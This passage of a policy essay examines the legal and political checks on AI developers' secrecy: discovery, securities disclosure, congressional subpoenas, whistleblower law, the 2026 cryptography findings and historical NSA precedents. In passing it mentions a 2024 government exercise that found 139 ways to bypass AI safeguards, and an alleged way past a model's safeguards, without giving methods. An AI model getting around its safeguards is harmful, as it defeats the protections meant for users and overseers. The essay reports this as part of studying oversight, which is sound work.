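The public still sees only a fraction of what the lawyers see. Protective orders commonly require the lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents after the case, and many cases settle before trial. Discovery is also limited to the subject of the dispute. Copyright suits have revealed much about training data, including Anthropic's download of more than seven million pirated books, but little about dangerous capabilities. Discovery in suits over harm to users could include safety tests. In 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, filed such a suit against OpenAI. But nobody can sue a developer merely because they doubt its reason for keeping something secret.

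### What investors can demand

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it now has to answer to investors as well. Federal securities law forbids misleading them about material facts, which are those that a reasonable investor would probably see as significantly changing the overall information available. If an event may or may not happen, courts decide whether it is material by considering both how likely it is and how large it would be.

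This resembles the inequality for testing a security justification, except that only harm to the company counts. Suppose a flaw in a model has a 5% chance of causing $40 billion of damage. Investors would want to know about it if the company had to pay for the damage, because its expected loss would be $2 billion, but the flaw might hardly matter to them if people unconnected to the company bore the cost.

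Companies can often withhold information legally. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in Macquarie v. Moab that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Unless another rule requires disclosure, a company that says nothing about how it monitors its AI agents is therefore legally safer than one that praises its monitoring and leaves out the failures. This gives lawyers a reason to cut safety claims from public documents. The law is stricter about registration statements for share offerings, where buyers can sue the company over a misleading omission without proving that it meant to deceive them.

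Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules limit secrecy more directly. When a company files an important contract, it can redact only terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. METR, by contrast, can approve redactions of material information.

The other rule, adopted by the SEC in 2023, gives companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they decide it is material. A company can delay for security reasons only if the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days at first. The company still decides whether the attack was material, but it cannot judge its own security justification. The same arrangement would suit many redactions in risk reports.

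Shareholders have trouble using these rules to uncover a secret. In most federal securities fraud suits, they can't get the company's documents through discovery until a judge has decided that the complaint is strong enough to proceed. They must therefore already know enough to write a detailed complaint, which usually means that a journalist, a regulator or an employee has found the problem first.

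In August, Anthropic published a lower figure for how much AI speeds up its research than it privately thought plausible. If it did so again, shareholders could call the statement a half-truth, but they would have to prove that the gap mattered to investors and that the company was at least reckless. METR criticised the August figure without having to prove either.

### What legislators can compel

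A congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents on any subject on which Congress could legislate, and the company can't refuse simply because they contain trade secrets or are covered by a nondisclosure agreement. For example, a committee could subpoena the full version of METR's November report on Anthropic from Anthropic, or from METR if METR kept a copy.

The committee would then decide whether to read the report in private or publish parts of it. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in the course of their work, which is how Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting in 1971. This protection makes a subpoena a stronger tool than any evaluator's contract, but it also gives developers reason to fear that politicians will leak or misuse their secrets.

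Enforcement is slow. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The alternative is a civil suit. The committee chair can usually issue subpoenas, but the minority cannot. Companies often hand over documents voluntarily to avoid a public fight, which lets them negotiate over what the committee sees.

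### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

All of these checks work better when an insider tells someone where to look. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe the developer has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

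Federal trade secret law protects anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. People who report securities violations to the SEC can collect 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who speaks to an outside evaluator. This gap matters in the dispute over three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides.

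OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

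Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives evaluators access to secrets needs rules about who may pass on what, and an employee with good intentions can break them. The rules could also be so vague that almost any frank conversation breaks them. To decide, an outsider would need to read the policy, the messages to METR and the record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. A lawsuit over the dismissals could make it public, though a settlement would probably keep it private.

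Whoever is right, the case will probably make other employees more careful. Military secrecy is harsher on insiders in one way, because an official who shows classified documents to an uncleared outsider can go to prison. But the official can lawfully take them to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, whose staff are cleared to read them. AI employees have no comparable specialist with legal authority to turn to. Legislators could partly fill the gap by protecting confidential reports to recognised evaluators, though they would have to decide which evaluators to recognise.

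### The encryption findings of December 2026

Company secrecy and military secrecy met in late 2026 over encryption. On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and that the request came some weeks before the report.

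In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. According to VandeHei, Google had made similar but smaller advances. OpenAI was also worried, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography.

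On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on weaknesses each had found in internet cryptography. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. The statement announced no pause. It described testing models for the ability to find such weaknesses as best practice, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing.

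The companies said they were withholding their methods and timelines. They also did not name the affected systems or say how much faster an attack would become, and they did not acknowledge either omission. Press reports add only a little detail. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects websites and online banking. VandeHei writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

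A company's actions can reveal part of a secret. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. The move may point to the weakness, or it may be ordinary caution after the NSA's warning.

Few people appear to have seen the evidence. The companies have restricted internal access to it and briefed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to VandeHei. The best confirmation from outside the United States comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes him as saying that the discovery is new and valid. He did not say whether his staff had checked the mathematics themselves, and no independent cryptographer has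 publicly reported checking it.

Anthropic handled another set of findings very differently. In November it privately showed outside cryptographers four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards, before publishing them on the 30th. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of more than 20 cryptographers, concluded that the main attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, treats the group's assessment as the important part.

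The few weeks of secrecy before publication led to rumours that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of one paper's title without adding a random number, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that keeping such a harmless result secret had caused unnecessary panic. thezvi replied that people were wrong to conclude from this result that nothing serious was going on, because the companies were holding other findings.

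The review group also asked AI companies to tell cryptographers what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Such a list would help defenders choose what to rely on, but attackers could target whatever was missing from it. The companies may therefore have had a good reason not to publish it yet, though they could still have shown it to the cryptographers privately.

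Moving to new standards will not make the methods safe to publish straight away. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Data stolen in 2026 will still have its old encryption in 2028. The companies should give a date for reviewing the secrecy, but that date might reasonably fall years after the new standards are in place.

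### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about discoveries that threaten systems in use. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that these discoveries need careful disclosure, with time to assess them and prepare a fix. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography became strong through open research and repeated attempts to break it. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of companies, so a pause would mainly delay the people trying to help.

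OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses, and the two AI companies have an obvious interest in continuing their research. Her argument does not depend on either interest, and separate discoveries of weaknesses by two companies support it.

However, the NSA's position is stronger than she allows in her article. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If research produces a working attack, a thief could use it without the expertise needed to discover it. The risk depends on how well the companies protect their findings, which outsiders cannot check. Restricting the work to a small team could reduce the chance of theft without stopping research. But if the NSA supervised the team, an agency that benefits from breaking codes would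 gain influence over what defenders learn. The NSA's public call for a rapid move to new standards suggests that it put defence first in this case.

### Earlier secrecy about codes

In the 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted for unclassified data. By 1974, IBM's researchers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and strengthened the design against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept both the method and the reasons for the cipher's design secret.

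Outside cryptographers suspected that the unexplained parts of the cipher hid a weakness. The Senate intelligence committee investigated, and its 1978 public summary said that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir independently discovered the attack and published it in 1990. In 1994 the IBM researcher Don Coppersmith explained the design, whose secret parts had made the cipher stronger. The cipher's weakness was its short key length, which was public, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days.

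IBM's security justification was largely true, but outsiders had to wait 16 years to find out. Senate investigators gave the public a partial answer much sooner because they could question the NSA about its secrets.

The NSA next tried to review academic work. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. If an author rejected the NSA's advice, a committee of five people with security clearances would consider the dispute. The NSA's director would appoint two, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three from people nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors would still be free to publish whatever they liked. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would damage research.

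Many researchers cooperated at first, and the NSA objected to few papers. But the system couldn't stop anyone who ignored it from publishing. In 1989, Xerox sent the agency a paper in which its employee Ralph Merkle described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox chose to comply. An outside reviewer disagreed and passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

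The 1981 plan would suit the AI companies' findings better in one respect. Most of its committee's members would have been chosen by someone other than the NSA but cleared to hear the agency's reasons. Nobody has announced a similar committee for the December findings. Such a committee would also need access to the companies' models, because a reviewer who sees only the finished proof cannot tell how easily another model could find it.

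Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies can inspect patent applications and have the Patent Office order private inventors to keep their inventions secret. An order lasts up to a year, and agencies can renew it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but disobeying the order can bring up to two years in prison. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Davida received one in 1978 for a cipher device, and the government withdrew it after a public outcry.

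The act offers more formal protection than a private request from the NSA, since it provides an expiry date, an appeal and compensation. But it applies only when someone files a patent application. A company that wants to keep a method secret has no reason to file one, and American law does not allow patents on abstract mathematics. The act therefore probably does not cover the December findings.

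### Which checks apply once an agency has the finding

When a company shares a finding with an agency, the available checks depend on whether the agency classifies what it receives.

| Check | Only the company has the finding | The agency has it but does not classify it | The agency classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of Information Act request | Does not apply | Applies, but the agency can use exemptions for trade secrets and for NSA activities | Applies, but the agency can also cite classification |
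| Classification appeals panel | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Congress | Can subpoena the company | Can also question the agency | Can question the agency through cleared members and staff |
| Securities disclosure | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules | SEC rules keep classified information out of filings |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | Judge can limit who reads it | The government may also claim the state secrets privilege | The same, with a stronger claim |
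| Outside cryptographers | At the company's invitation | At the company's invitation, if it is willing to displease the agency | Only with clearance for the classified material |

The middle column is the worst case for outsiders, because the company can cite the agency's wishes as a reason for silence, but no official has had to describe the damage or set an end date. Neither the companies nor the NSA has said whether any of the December findings are classified. The agency's analysis of them could be classified, because the executive order lists cryptology among its categories. It is much less clear that receiving a copy of the findings would let the government classify the version the company keeps.

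A freedom of information request to the NSA would be unlikely to succeed. A 1959 law lets the agency withhold even unclassified information about its activities. After Google disclosed in January 2010 that hackers in China had attacked it, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked for the NSA's communications with the company. In 2012, a federal appeals court let the agency refuse even to say whether it had any. The agency would find that harder now, because it has publicly acknowledged that AI companies disclosed discoveries to it, but it could still withhold what they told it.

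An agency can also keep an unclassified finding secret by not publishing it. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a 2024 exercise, organised with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which researchers found 139 new ways to bypass the safeguards of AI systems. People familiar with the study told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

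Congress has the best remaining check. The law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, and their cleared staff could compare what the companies told the NSA with what they told the public. A committee could then publish a short summary, as the Senate did in 1978. In an earlier case, Senator Mark Warner helped bring secret testing to light by mentioning it in public. Claude Mythos found flaws in classified government systems during those tests with intelligence agencies, according to an Associated Press report described by Capacity.

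The NSA's role now extends well beyond cryptography. According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a planned release to trusted partners. The benchmark for deciding which models qualify is not public, and Just Security notes that the NSA designates them by a secret procedure. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime".

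When a government reviews a model in secret, the developer can be left unable to check the evidence, as its own critics usually are. In June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible way past the models' safeguards. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and concluded that other companies' models could already do the same thing. Outsiders could not judge this argument from marginal risk without seeing the report.
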